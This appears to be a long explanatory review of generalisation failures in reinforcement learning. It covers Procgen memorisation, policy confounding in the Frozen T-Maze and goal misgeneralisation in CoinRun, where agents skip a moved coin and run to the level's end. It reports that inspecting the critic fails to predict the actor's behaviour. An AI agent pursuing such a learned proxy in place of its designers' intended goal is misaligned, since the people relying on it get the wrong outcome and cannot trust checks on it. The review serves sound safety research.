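| Random actions | Replaces some of the agent's actions with random ones | Larger improvement than any technique above |
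| Higher entropy bonus | Rewards the policy for staying less predictable | About as large as with random actions |

Added randomness helped most, but those agents trained for 512 million steps and the L2 agents for 256 million, so the comparison is not quite even. Combining L2, data augmentation and batch normalisation worked only slightly better than using one of them, which suggests that they address much the same problem. The researchers had little success combining added randomness with the other techniques and could not explain why.

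This result seems to contradict Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, who found that sticky actions did not prevent memorising, but they also saw test scores improve a little when they trained with sticky actions or random starting positions. Randomness can reduce memorising without preventing it, because it makes a memorised route less reliable but not useless.

With 500 training levels, replacing the small network with the larger one also raised the share of unseen levels solved from 70.5% to 80.3%. An even deeper and wider network did better still, but further increases in size helped less. Adding levels helped more than improving the network. With the larger network, going from 500 to 4,000 levels added another 15.6 percentage points.

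In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, regularisation closed only part of the gap between training on 500 levels and training on an unlimited number. An agent trained on 500 levels with batch normalisation scored 7.47 on unseen levels, while one trained on unlimited levels scored 9.05. Adding L2 regularisation and data augmentation raised the 500-level score to 7.99, closing about a third of the gap. Their own method scored 8.23, closing about half. It splits the training levels into groups, trains a separate policy for each on top of a shared network, and acts on the average of these policies, so a trick that works only in one group's levels has less influence on what the agent does.

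### Training on states that do not matter

Random actions also take an agent to places it would otherwise never visit, which may be part of why they help. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) studies the value of training in such places. Its simplest example is a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre. The agent starts each of four training levels at the end of a different arm, and each level has its own background colour. The best move is always straight towards the centre, so each colour goes with one direction. A PPO agent learned all four levels but did not reliably reach the goal when the background was white.

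An agent that also practises from the other arms of each level has to move in all four directions on every background, so colour no longer predicts the right move. The extra starting points break this spurious correlation even though the best route through the original level never passes through them. Weltevrede and colleagues compare this to data augmentation, because the agent in effect practises the same situation in several colours.

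The Explore-Go method begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration of random length. The agent then starts the task from wherever it ends up, and learns only from what happens afterwards. The main test was Four Rooms, a grid of four connected rooms where the doorways, the goal and the agent's starting position vary. Agents trained on 200 levels and were tested on 200 others with new doorway and goal positions. The exploration lasted up to 50 steps, and the results cover 20 runs of 8 million steps each. Explore-Go improved test performance with both DQN and PPO. Its agents also learned from less data, because the exploration steps counted towards the 8 million.

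A competing method that explored throughout training covered more states and actions than Explore-Go but generalised less well. Weltevrede and colleagues attribute this to errors in the agent's value estimates. DQN estimates an action's value partly from its own estimate for the next state, which tends to be poor in places the agent rarely visits. Learning from these errors can create new spurious correlations. With Explore-Go, the agent tries to reach the goal from wherever exploration ended, so it learns what its actions lead to from there. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments do not fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accurate value estimates, and most of their tasks involve reaching a particular place.

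They also tried Explore-Go in a first-person labyrinth based on the video game Doom, with 4 possible goal positions in training and 14 in testing. Agents with and without it did about equally well in training, but those with it did significantly better in testing.

### What recent Procgen scores measure

For the hard version of the Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 training levels instead of the usual 200. They chose that number because it is close to where generalisation begins, so we should expect a large gap between training and test performance. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that the gap means little without a comparison to random play.

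Heist is a maze game in which the agent collects keys to open locks and steal a gem. Agents trained for 25 million steps had an average return of 6.94 out of 10 on their 200 training levels. On unseen levels they scored 3.00, compared with 3.15 for an agent choosing actions at random. Longer training had raised the training score but had not measurably improved performance on new levels.

Keshari's CoinRun agents support Kirk and colleagues' warning about small gaps. After only 8 million steps, the agents had learned too little to have memorised much. Their gap was 0.02, but their return on unseen levels was 5.72, not far above the 5 that an agent can get with its observations masked.

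Test scores also depend on how the agent picks its actions. A policy gives each action a probability, and a test can either sample from those probabilities or always take the most probable action. In Miner, a digging game, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on unseen levels when sampling and 0.60 when always taking the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. Keshari examined the published code of 12 Procgen projects. Of the 11 that tested on unseen levels, 9 did not explicitly choose a method at the point of testing.

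### Regularities that every level shares

Testing on unseen levels from the same generator is still common. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) describes CoinRun agents trained on 20 levels and tested on 500 new ones. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains agents inside a learned simulation of 200 Procgen levels and tests them on later levels of the same games. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) also trains on the first 200 levels and tests on the following ones.

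This design has the same limitation as the maze generator that always puts the exit in the top right corner. In CoinRun, an agent that has learned to run right and avoid obstacles does as well in the test as one that looks for the coin. A masked agent can collect half the coins, which shows how little a policy needs to perceive the coin.

The remedies for memorising do not remove this ambiguity. Random actions and Explore-Go can change where the agent is in a level, but the coin stays at the far right, as it did in all of the roughly 2 million levels of the unbounded condition. When Langosco and colleagues later moved the coin, their agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

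## The icy T-maze: shortcuts that an agent's own habits create

In CoinRun, the program that generates the levels creates the link between the coin and the end of the level. An agent can also produce a spurious cue itself, because its policy determines which situations it keeps meeting in training. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) named this effect policy confounding and built a small maze, the Frozen T-Maze, to demonstrate it.

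The agent starts at the left of the maze, where it sees a green or purple signal that disappears as soon as it moves. A green goal and a purple goal are at the right-hand end. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for every step. It always sees its own location, and its network receives the last ten observations, so the signal is still available when it nears the goals. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes the classic T-maze, a memory test in which nothing the agent sees along the corridor indicates what the signal was. The Frozen T-Maze has room for an upper and a lower path, so the agent can also keep track of the colour by taking a different path for each one.

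An agent trained with PPO learns to take one path after a green signal and the other after a purple one. After it leaves the start, its location indicates which goal is rewarded, so it can ignore the signal. For the test, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes agents slide from the upper path to the lower one and vice versa. The signal, goals and rewards stay the same. The average return in the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as the agents settled on their two paths, although they still did well in the maze without ice.

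### How the shortcut forms

The link between the upper path and green comes from the agent's own behaviour, not from the maze. Suppose that the two colours are equally common and that the agent's path matches the colour, upper for green and lower for purple, in a share p of episodes. The agent could choose a goal by remembering the signal, or it could use a position rule, going to the green goal from the upper path and the purple goal from the lower one. The position rule is correct in a share p of episodes, so its average payoff at the goal is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

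| Share p | Payoff from position | Payoff from the signal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (paths chosen at random) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, with ice | −1 | 1 | 2 |

In the 5 by 5 maze, the generator determined how often training included situations that distinguished the two goals. In the T-maze, the agent itself makes such situations rarer as its behaviour becomes more consistent. This process can reinforce itself. Once the agent's choice of goal depends partly on its position, it earns more reward by keeping the two paths separate, and separate paths make position a better guide to the correct goal. An agent that took the same path for both colours would have to keep remembering the signal.

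Suau and colleagues tested directly whether the agent had stopped using the signal, since a low score on ice does not prove that it had. They gave the network the same series of observations twice, once with the colour swapped, and measured how much its choice of action changed. Before training, the swap made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect in the top-right cell, just before the goals. That effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and vanished by 100,000, while the signal had become more and more important in the starting cell. The agent had therefore begun to learn the general rule and then lost it.

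### Enough for every situation, or enough for one policy

The theory in *Bad Habits* concerns which facts an agent needs to keep. A state s here is the agent's whole history of locations, actions and signals, and a representation Φ(s) retains some of those facts and drops the rest. Suau and colleagues call a representation Markov if the retained facts are as good as the full history for predicting the reward and the next retained facts. For every state s, action a and next state s′, this requires:

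R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) and P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

In the T-maze, the original signal and the agent's current location are enough to predict the reward in every situation. This representation is also minimal, because the agent could not do so without both facts.

A representation is π-Markov if the same conditions hold in the states that a policy π visits, for the actions it takes there. Under the trained policy, location alone is enough after the first move. If a policy never leaves the starting cell, the representation doesn't need to include any facts, because nothing changes.

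Proposition 1 is that for every policy and every minimal representation, some π-Markov representation needs no additional facts in the states the policy visits, and that for some policies it needs strictly fewer. The first part holds because facts that predict correctly in all possible states also do so in the states the policy visits. The T-maze proves the second part. The signal is needed to distinguish "on the upper path after green" from "on the upper path after purple", but the trained policy never takes the upper path after purple.

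The proposition shows that a smaller representation exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. A lookup table with a separate entry for every state would keep the signal, but a neural network can learn to ignore an input that no longer affects its reward. Suau and colleagues suggest that the network may forget the signal's importance after repeated training on the same paths.

They also prove that a π-Markov representation with fewer facts than a minimal one must be confounded by the policy. This means observing the agent somewhere gives a different prediction from placing it there. Under the trained policy, an agent at the green goal always receives +1. If an experimenter put it there without regard to the signal, the reward could be +1 or −1. The proof is by contradiction. If observing and placing always gave the same prediction, the smaller set of facts would be enough in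 every state, and the larger set would not be minimal.

Suau and colleagues use the term "out-of-trajectory generalisation" for coping with unfamiliar routes through a familiar environment. In their example, an office robot fetches coffee by a direct corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy. That route had always been possible, whereas a wet floor would have been a new condition. The distinction between new routes and new conditions is not exact, because a blocked corridor and a patch of ice also change the environment. But the ice only moves the agent between cells that it could already move between, so the test requires no new skill.

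### Two more environments and several remedies

Suau and colleagues tested the same idea in two other small grids.

| Environment | What the task requires | What the usual route allows | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key2Door | Collect a key at one end of a corridor, then open a door at the other, remembering whether the key has been collected | From the third cell on, the agent can infer from its location that it has the key | The agent starts near the door, without the key |
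| Diversion | Cross a grid with two rows, using both row and column | The column is enough, because the agent never leaves the top row | A sign forces the agent into the bottom row |

In Diversion, the agent can see its row at every step but still learns to ignore it, so the problem is not limited to memory.

The remedies all broaden the range of routes in the training data. PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from what its current policy has just done. DQN is off-policy and learns from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that can go back to when the agent was still exploring. The results below are averages over ten runs.

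| Training method | Frozen T-Maze | Diversion | Key2Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Test return falls | Test return falls | Test return falls |
| PPO with random actions | No late fall | Improvement | No improvement |
| DQN, large buffer | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |
| DQN, small buffer | Test return falls | Worse than with a large buffer | Worse than with a large buffer |
| DQN, small buffer, continued exploration | Good | Improvement | No improvement |

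In the T-maze, the large buffer held 100,000 steps and the small one 10,000. A small buffer soon reflects only the habits of recent policies, which gives DQN much the same problem as PPO. Random actions replaced 20% of PPO's choices, and with continued exploration the agent acted randomly 10% of the time.

Adding random moves probably has little effect in Key2Door because the agent nearly always has the key by the time it reaches the door. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) calculated how often this happens in a slightly different version of the corridor with two possible moves. Even an agent that moved at random had the key in 83.2% of its visits to the last cell, and one that made the best move 90% of the time had it in 99.9%. A perfect agent still makes the best move 90% of the time when a fifth of its moves are replaced with random ones, since half of the random moves are correct by chance.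 That much noise therefore leaves the correlation between reaching the door and having the key almost intact.

Old data can also mislead an agent if the policy that produced it had more information than the agent does. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that were trained to play the video game Pong from a skilled player's games but couldn't see the opponent's position. The skilled player had chosen its shots according to where the opponent was, so shots to the centre looked more effective than they were. None of the DQN variants in the test learned to play well.

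### Giving more weight to rare situations

*Breaking Habits* also investigates a remedy that changes how much the agent learns from each situation. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO can weight an action by its expected return, called its Q-value, or by its advantage, which is the Q-value minus the critic's estimate for the situation. Suau proves that if the critic ignores some of the facts, the advantage equals:

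(1 − P) × (Q − Q̃)

P is the probability of this exact state-action pair among all the pairs that the critic cannot distinguish from it, and Q̃ is the average value of the other pairs, weighted by how often they occur. The factor 1 − P shrinks as the state-action pair becomes more routine.

Suppose that in Key2Door the critic estimates value from location alone. In the last cell, moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. Under a random policy, the corresponding advantages are 0.305 and −0.695. Once the agent makes the best move 90% of the time, they are 0.006 and −0.994. Success then has almost no influence on learning, while the rare mistake of arriving without the key has a large one. With raw Q-values, that mistake would have a weight of 0, so the agent would learn nothing directly from it.

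In all three environments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and the altered versions, while those trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. PPO normally uses advantages, yet it failed in *Bad Habits*. Suau hypothesizes that this is because most PPO code rescales the advantages within each batch, so even a batch of tiny values produces a full-sized update. In Key2Door, agents trained with this rescaling did fail the test. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-maze.

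The advantage-trained agent in the T-maze used the signal throughout and also kept taking varied paths, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit came from the weighting and how much from the lack of a fixed route. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments, since all three grids were designed to expose the problem. The proof also assumes that the Q-values come at least partly from actual returns. The result would no longer hold in this form if they came only from a network that ignored the same facts.

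### Agents that read the clock

A fixed policy can make a relevant fact redundant, and it can also make an irrelevant one useful. If an agent always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, the number of steps so far determines where it is. It can then choose its moves just by counting steps, but a delay of a single step would mistime every later move.

*Bad Habits* takes this example from *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, in which Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* with a reward for moving right. Heat maps of the parts of the image that influenced the agent highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target training reward of 5,000.

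Song and colleagues then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and tested the agents on 11 unseen levels. The average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with a small convolutional network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA-CNN, where the standard deviation between runs was 40. The scoreboard had therefore lowered test rewards somewhat, but covering it left most of the gap between training and test rewards.

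This intervention is better evidence than the heat maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) reports that heat maps for the maze game Amidar seemed to highlight enemies more strongly when they were near the player, but moving the enemies showed that distance had at best a very weak effect. The scoreboard-only agent is also limited evidence, because it shows that the cue was enough for training but not that an agent with the whole image would rely on it.

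Song and colleagues introduced the term observational overfitting for any reliance on parts of the observation that are irrelevant to how the environment works. They model an observation as a combination of features that mean the same thing in every level and features that vary by level, such as background textures. In a simple linear control task, adding irrelevant features widened the generalisation gap, and adding layers to the policy narrowed it.

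Some of these features don't depend on the agent's habits. Clouds in *Sonic* move across the screen as the character advances, so they indicate progress at any speed, whereas the timer indicates progress only if the agent moves at a regular pace. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes agents that had to stop at a reward zone on a track while their speed varied at random, which made time an unreliable guide. They stopped accurately even at speeds outside the training range, so they had learned to track distance instead of time.

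### Agents put on somebody else's path

Other researchers have moved agents off their usual routes without identifying a specific cue. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained DQN agents on Amidar, a game in which the player earns points for travelling each line of a grid for the first time. When one line was already filled in at the start, an agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude. Longer training made the agents slightly worse in altered games, as policy confounding would predict. Starting each training episode with 50 random actions helped most, and nearly doubled the reward agents earned when they started from positions in human games.

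In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) had a simulated robot's controller take over from another mid-run. PPO controllers for a humanoid robot failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests, but in 81.6% of tests where they took over from another PPO controller. Nearly all the takeover positions were recoverable, since the original controllers could continue from them. With a more stable four-legged robot, the failure rate after a takeover was only 3.5%.

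Suau and colleagues interpret the humanoid result as a simple form of policy confounding, in which the agent relies on its own habitual posture. But the robot may have fallen only because it had no practice balancing from other postures, which would be a capability failure with no spurious cue involved. The T-maze is clearer evidence because the agent on ice can still walk to either goal.

### Planted cues and more varied levels

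A cue that a designer has planted can be easy to remove. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a pole-balancing task with four useful inputs and eight spurious ones, where the solution was to hide the spurious inputs from the policy. A scoreboard can be hidden in the same way, but the spurious cue in the T-maze is the agent's location, which the agent needs in order to navigate. Moving the cue is also difficult. If a maze generator always puts the cheese in the top right corner, an experimenter can move the cheese, but the T-maze's generator has no setting that ties a path to a colour.

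More varied levels should weaken a shortcut based on the clock, since obstacles would no longer come at the same time in every level. They may not remove a shortcut like the one in the T-maze, but Suau and colleagues did not test this. If every new maze had an upper and a lower path, "go up on green" would work in all of them, and the agent's position would still indicate the signal's colour. The agent needs to sometimes end up on the upper path after a purple signal, which could happen if some of the training mazes had ice. If all of them had ice, the link would just reverse, and being on the lower path after the ice would indicate green.

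Starting some episodes from unusual positions is a more general way to provide that experience, but the positions must be varied enough. Lan and colleagues trained humanoid controllers with SAC, an off-policy method, and started some episodes from positions reached by other controllers. When these positions came from one other controller, the failure rate after a takeover from an unfamiliar SAC controller rose from 38.0% to 55.7%, but with eight it fell to 11.4%. Restarting from positions in the agent's own past for which it now predicted poor performance reduced the rate to 5.8% without any other controllers. Explore-Go, which begins training episodes with a period of exploration, applies a similar idea, but an early version, *Explore-Go* (2024), improved generalisation in only some of the Procgen games.

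Such habits also occur outside small grids. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports that a drone controller trained on one racetrack crashed after researchers added a gate, even though the gate lay on its existing path. Another such controller turned right on an unfamiliar track and crashed because the first turn in training had been to the right. A generalist controller in the same work could race on a broad range of unseen tracks. But reinforcement learning does not always produce narrower habits than other training methods. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) reports that robot controllers trained by reinforcement learning covered a wider range of movements than those trained to imitate demonstrations. They also recovered when an object moved mid-task, while the controllers trained by imitation continued as if the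 object were still in its original place.

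## CoinRun with the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun to find out whether their agents had learned to collect it or to reach the end of the level. They used PPO to train agents with a convolutional network and no memory for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. That many levels had been more than enough to prevent memorising in the earlier CoinRun experiments. The coin was next to the wall at the right-hand end of every training level, but in the test levels it could be anywhere the agent could reach.

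The agents still crossed the test levels skilfully but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end. Agents trained with several different random seeds behaved this way. Other shifts destroy the skill itself. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues give the example of changing the image contrast, which causes a capability failure in the same game.

### Coins collected by accident

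An agent that ignores the coin still collects it sometimes, because the coin is often in its path. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues measured how often this happens. A simple program that switched at random between moving right, jumping to the right and moving down to the right collected the coin in 55.5% of levels with a randomly placed coin. An agent trained on ordinary levels, using the method of Langosco and colleagues, collected it in 59.1%. The small difference may only mean that the agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

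Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, based on how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. Even agents trained with every coin at the end of the level missed the coin less often than this baseline predicts, so seeing the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

### Random coins in 2% of training levels

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They counted two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, which they measured in the training levels, the agent died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end of the level. In goal misgeneralisation, which they measured in levels with randomly placed coins, the agent missed the coin and went to the end.

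When the coin was placed at random in 2% of the training levels, goal misgeneralisation became much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. Koch, Langosco and colleagues had posted an earlier version of the experiment online in 2021. One commenter, Adam Shimi, noted that 2% was enough to cut the failure rate to a third.

This is a large effect for such a small difference in reward. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin misses it in 41% of the levels with a randomly placed coin, as in the test by Armstrong and colleagues. If 2% of training levels have a randomly placed coin, the agent loses at most 0.02 × 0.41 = 0.008, or 0.8% of its reward, by ignoring the coin. The two policies in the 5 by 5 maze differed by about the same amount.

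Such a small difference may have been enough because an agent that misses the coin can spend a long time at the far wall. If a normal episode takes 100 steps and one with a missed coin runs to the 1,000-step limit, the 0.8% of episodes with a missed coin make up about 7% of the training steps. The 2% figure is not a general rule, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues later found in mazes that a small share may not be enough.

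### Random coins near the end of the level

Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory (an LSTM). They trained on almost 100 million levels, a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues, and averaged their results over 10 training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, and despite the memory and the additional levels, the agents still went to the end when the coin was moved. Making the moved coin invisible hardly changed their scores, which suggests that the agents had collected coins only by accident.

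Shah and colleagues then varied how far from the end the coin could be. Agents trained with the coin in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it anywhere in the level. In training, the coin was 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along, and about two-thirds of the levels had it short of the end. Far more levels had the coin away from the end than in the 2% experiment, but its positions covered a much narrower range.

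The agents therefore collected coins in parts of the level where they had never seen one in training. This may be because the view follows the character, so a coin near the start looks much like a coin near the end. If so, training with a similarly narrow range of coin positions might not be enough to produce this behavior in a game that always shows the whole level.

Both teams knew which cue to vary, but Shah and colleagues note that in practice it is hard to anticipate all the relevant kinds of variety before deployment. They also caution that researchers designed many of the known examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so these examples provide little evidence of how common it is.

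### What the critic and the actor learned

To find out what the agent had learned to value, Langosco and colleagues compared its critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

Langosco and colleagues also mapped how strongly each pixel influenced the critic's estimate. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They are weaker evidence than the comparison of images, because the direction of an influence was often hard to interpret. Deadly saws, for example, sometimes seemed to raise the estimate. Langosco and colleagues conclude from the maps only that the wall appeared more important than the coin, which may still have mattered somewhat.

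Another test used a permeable end wall. If the actor had learned the same proxy goal as the critic, the agent should have stopped at the wall or returned to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and every time it went through and kept moving right, so the true rate of exceptions is probably below 3%. In a typical episode, the agent moved on even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

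The actor and critic can diverge like this because the critic's estimates are used only during training, not to choose the trained agent's actions. The two share convolutional layers but have separate layers after that. In training, the agent always touched the coin before it could go any further, and the episode ended there. Stopping at the wall and continuing right would therefore have earned the same reward, and the actor got no training on what to do beyond the wall.

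Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's proxy as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Their result also means that checking the critic is not a reliable way to predict what an agent will do, because the actor could run past the coin even if the critic had learned to value it correctly.

### Whether the network still detects the coin

A network could detect the coin without using it, or fail to detect the coin in an unfamiliar place. Koch and colleagues looked for signs of either in an agent that other researchers had trained and analysed in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). In ordinary levels, one feature in its network seemed to respond to coins, and the coin seemed to raise the critic's estimate.

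When Koch and colleagues moved the coin, it generally no longer appeared to raise the estimate, and no single feature picked out coins regardless of their surroundings. Several features still responded to coins together with other things, such as saws or coloured ground, so the network was sensitive to the coin in some way. The agent ran past the coin to the end, like the ones they had trained. The test levels came from a slightly different version of CoinRun from the one that agent had trained on, so the coin's position was not the only change.

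In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with a PPO agent that could hand individual decisions to an expert, a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. The first agent asked for help when it was uncertain which action to take. The researchers tested different rules for detecting this uncertainty, such as whether even the most probable action had a low probability, on 1,000 levels each.

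Asking for help improved the agent's score, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it encountered a coin in the middle of the level. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because it brought in the expert earlier. Trinh and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector, a program that flags observations unlike those in training. Their best version did about as well as asking at random, and its requests were not correlated with the appearance of the coin.

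They then trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. One received the game image, and the other received only the activity of the agent's penultimate layer.

| What the controller received | Requests for help with the coin present | Requests for help with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's penultimate layer | 6.1% | 13.4% |

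The second controller tended to call for help near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. This was still a good strategy, since many coins in the test levels were on ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one late layer of the network, because a controller may fail to use information that is present, and earlier layers could still respond to the coin, as the features found by Koch and colleagues seem to.

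Recent studies have used CoinRun to study other shifts. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that can ask an expert for help, trains them on easy levels and tests them on hard ones. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) uses a trained PPO agent in two altered versions of the game. In one, a coin that looks the same as before sometimes subtracts 10 points instead of adding them. In the other, a gust of wind sometimes pushes the agent to the left when it jumps. These tests change the difficulty, the reward or the physics, so they do not show whether newer agents would still run past a moved coin.

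### Learning from test levels without rewards

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent's goal without giving it any rewards in levels with randomly placed coins. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), starts with an agent trained on ordinary levels. The agent explores 50 of the new levels, moving mainly to the right, and saves the images from its first 50 steps in each.

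ACE compares these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produces two candidate reward functions. In this experiment, one rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin. A person then looks at two images, one typical of each candidate, and picks the one that shows the intended goal. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps in levels with randomly placed coins, with the chosen function in place of the real reward. A "prudent" version skips the human choice and tries to maximise the average of the two functions.

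| Agent | Information from levels with moved coins | Levels in which it got the coin | Lead over random program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random program that moves right | None | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | Images without rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent | Images without rewards and one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the ACE result as a more than fourfold improvement, because the lead over the random program rose from 3.63 to 16.20 percentage points. The improvement is smaller when measured by failures, since the share of levels in which the agent did not get the coin fell from 40.87% to 28.30%, a reduction of about 31%. They did not report how well an agent does when trained with randomly placed coins from the start, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures were avoidable.

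The test used 50,000 levels, so the differences between these particular agents are very unlikely to be due to a lucky selection of levels. But each agent has only one figure, with no measure of how much results vary between training runs. The percentages are also not comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

The agents' behaviour is better evidence that their goals differed. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it, whereas the ACE agent turned back and collected the coin. An agent that had only become better at avoiding monsters would have had no reason to turn back.

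ACE needs information that the standard agent never had. It has access to the new kind of level in advance, so somebody must already know about the shift or be able to collect examples of it. A human also tells the agent which reward is correct, but this takes only one bit of information because ACE has already narrowed the candidates to two. Choosing among eight would take three bits, which is still very little, but no choice would help if the intended goal were not among the candidates. Outsiders cannot easily check how reliably ACE finds the intended goal because the algorithm is proprietary.

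The result also bears on Shah and colleagues' stricter definition of goal misgeneralisation, which requires an agent to be capable of the intended task after a little tuning. ACE's extra 100,000 steps are 0.05% of the original 200 million. The agent learned to collect more coins, and even to go back for them, with so little extra training that it was probably at least partly capable of the task already, even if its network had previously made little use of the coin.

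### A habit or a goal

"Move right" can describe a habit as well as a goal. Reward made the agent more likely to move right in training, and it may have just kept doing so. On this view, the agent was never trying to get anywhere, and the word "goal" adds nothing to a description of its behaviour.

Koch and colleagues themselves gave some support to this view. They suggested that training favours the policy because its actions are simple, since the agent only has to go as far right as possible. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a blog post about the experiment, offers a guess, still to be tested, about why simplicity might matter. A simpler policy constrains fewer of the network's parameters, so more settings of the network produce it and training is more likely to arrive at one of them. The post also points out that "go to the end of the level" and "always travel to the right"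 are different rules that do equally well in training.

The agent's behaviour at the permeable wall supports the second rule, because it kept going after reaching the place where the level normally ends. But the agent does more than press one button, since it adjusts its jumps to obstacles in levels it has never seen. In one level from Armstrong and colleagues, it also stayed on the left instead of approaching a group of monsters. A collection of reflexes, such as jumping when a saw is near, might still produce all of this behaviour.

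A better test would use a level where the end is on the left, or where the agent has to go left first to reach it. An agent with the goal of reaching the end should go left if it has the skill, whereas an agent with a habit of moving right should get stuck. Langosco and colleagues do not report such a test, and they applied their formal test for goal-directed behaviour only to a small gridworld.

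Whether the objection succeeds also depends on what counts as a goal. The definition from Shah and colleagues requires only that the agent's behaviour accomplish some task well, so a habit that reliably takes it to the end of the level qualifies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) concerns goals that a network represents internally, including ones it has learned to represent only implicitly. The critic's high estimate for the end wall cannot be a represented goal that guides the trained agent, because the actor carries on past the wall.

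*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes testing whether an agent intends an outcome by checking whether it changes its policy when it no longer needs that policy to get the outcome. If an experimenter puts the coin directly in front of an agent that was going to the end of the level to get it, the agent should stop going there. The agent trained on ordinary levels continued to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin, though this does not establish that it intended to reach the end. An agent trained with coins in varied places passed the test.

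Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because the result depends on how the researcher models the agent and specifies its possible goals. A goal can always be described in more or less detail, and several descriptions may fit the same behaviour. In CoinRun, "reach the wall", "reach the end" and "move right" all fit the agent's behaviour in ordinary levels. Their objection is strongest where no experiment distinguishes the candidate goals. The permeable-wall experiment did distinguish two of the CoinRun goals, so some of these disagreements concern what the agent will do, not only how to describe it.

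How much the objection matters depends on what people use the experiment to argue. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites it to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its designers have specified the reward correctly. The practical part of that argument holds even if the agent has only a habit, because training with a correct reward still produced skilled behaviour that missed the coin. The experiment is weaker evidence that an agent would overcome new obstacles to pursue a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues state that they have not shown that their agents carry out any internal search or optimisation.

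Newer experiments on other agents make a pure habit of movement less plausible as a general explanation. Brown and Young tested agents in mazes with two objects and used some of each agent's choices to give every object a score. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. A preferred direction of movement could not easily produce such consistent choices in randomly generated mazes. But those agents had learned to find an object whose position changed from maze to maze, whereas the CoinRun agent could always succeed during training by going right.

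## The maze with cheese always in the top right corner

An agent can finish a CoinRun level by moving right, so it is hard to tell whether it is pursuing a goal or just has a habit of moving that way. A random maze reduces this problem because no single direction leads through it, and the route to the opposite corner often includes moves away from that corner. An agent that keeps reaching the corner in unfamiliar mazes must be taking the walls into account. Langosco and colleagues used such mazes for a second experiment, which put an idea from 2019 into practice.

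### Thought experiments about maze exits

Vladimir Mikulik's essay *2-D Robustness* (August 2019) treated capability failure and goal misgeneralisation, though not yet under those names, as failures along two separate dimensions of robustness. On this view, more robust capabilities are an improvement only if the objective is robust too. Mikulik admitted that there was no obvious way to measure the two dimensions separately.

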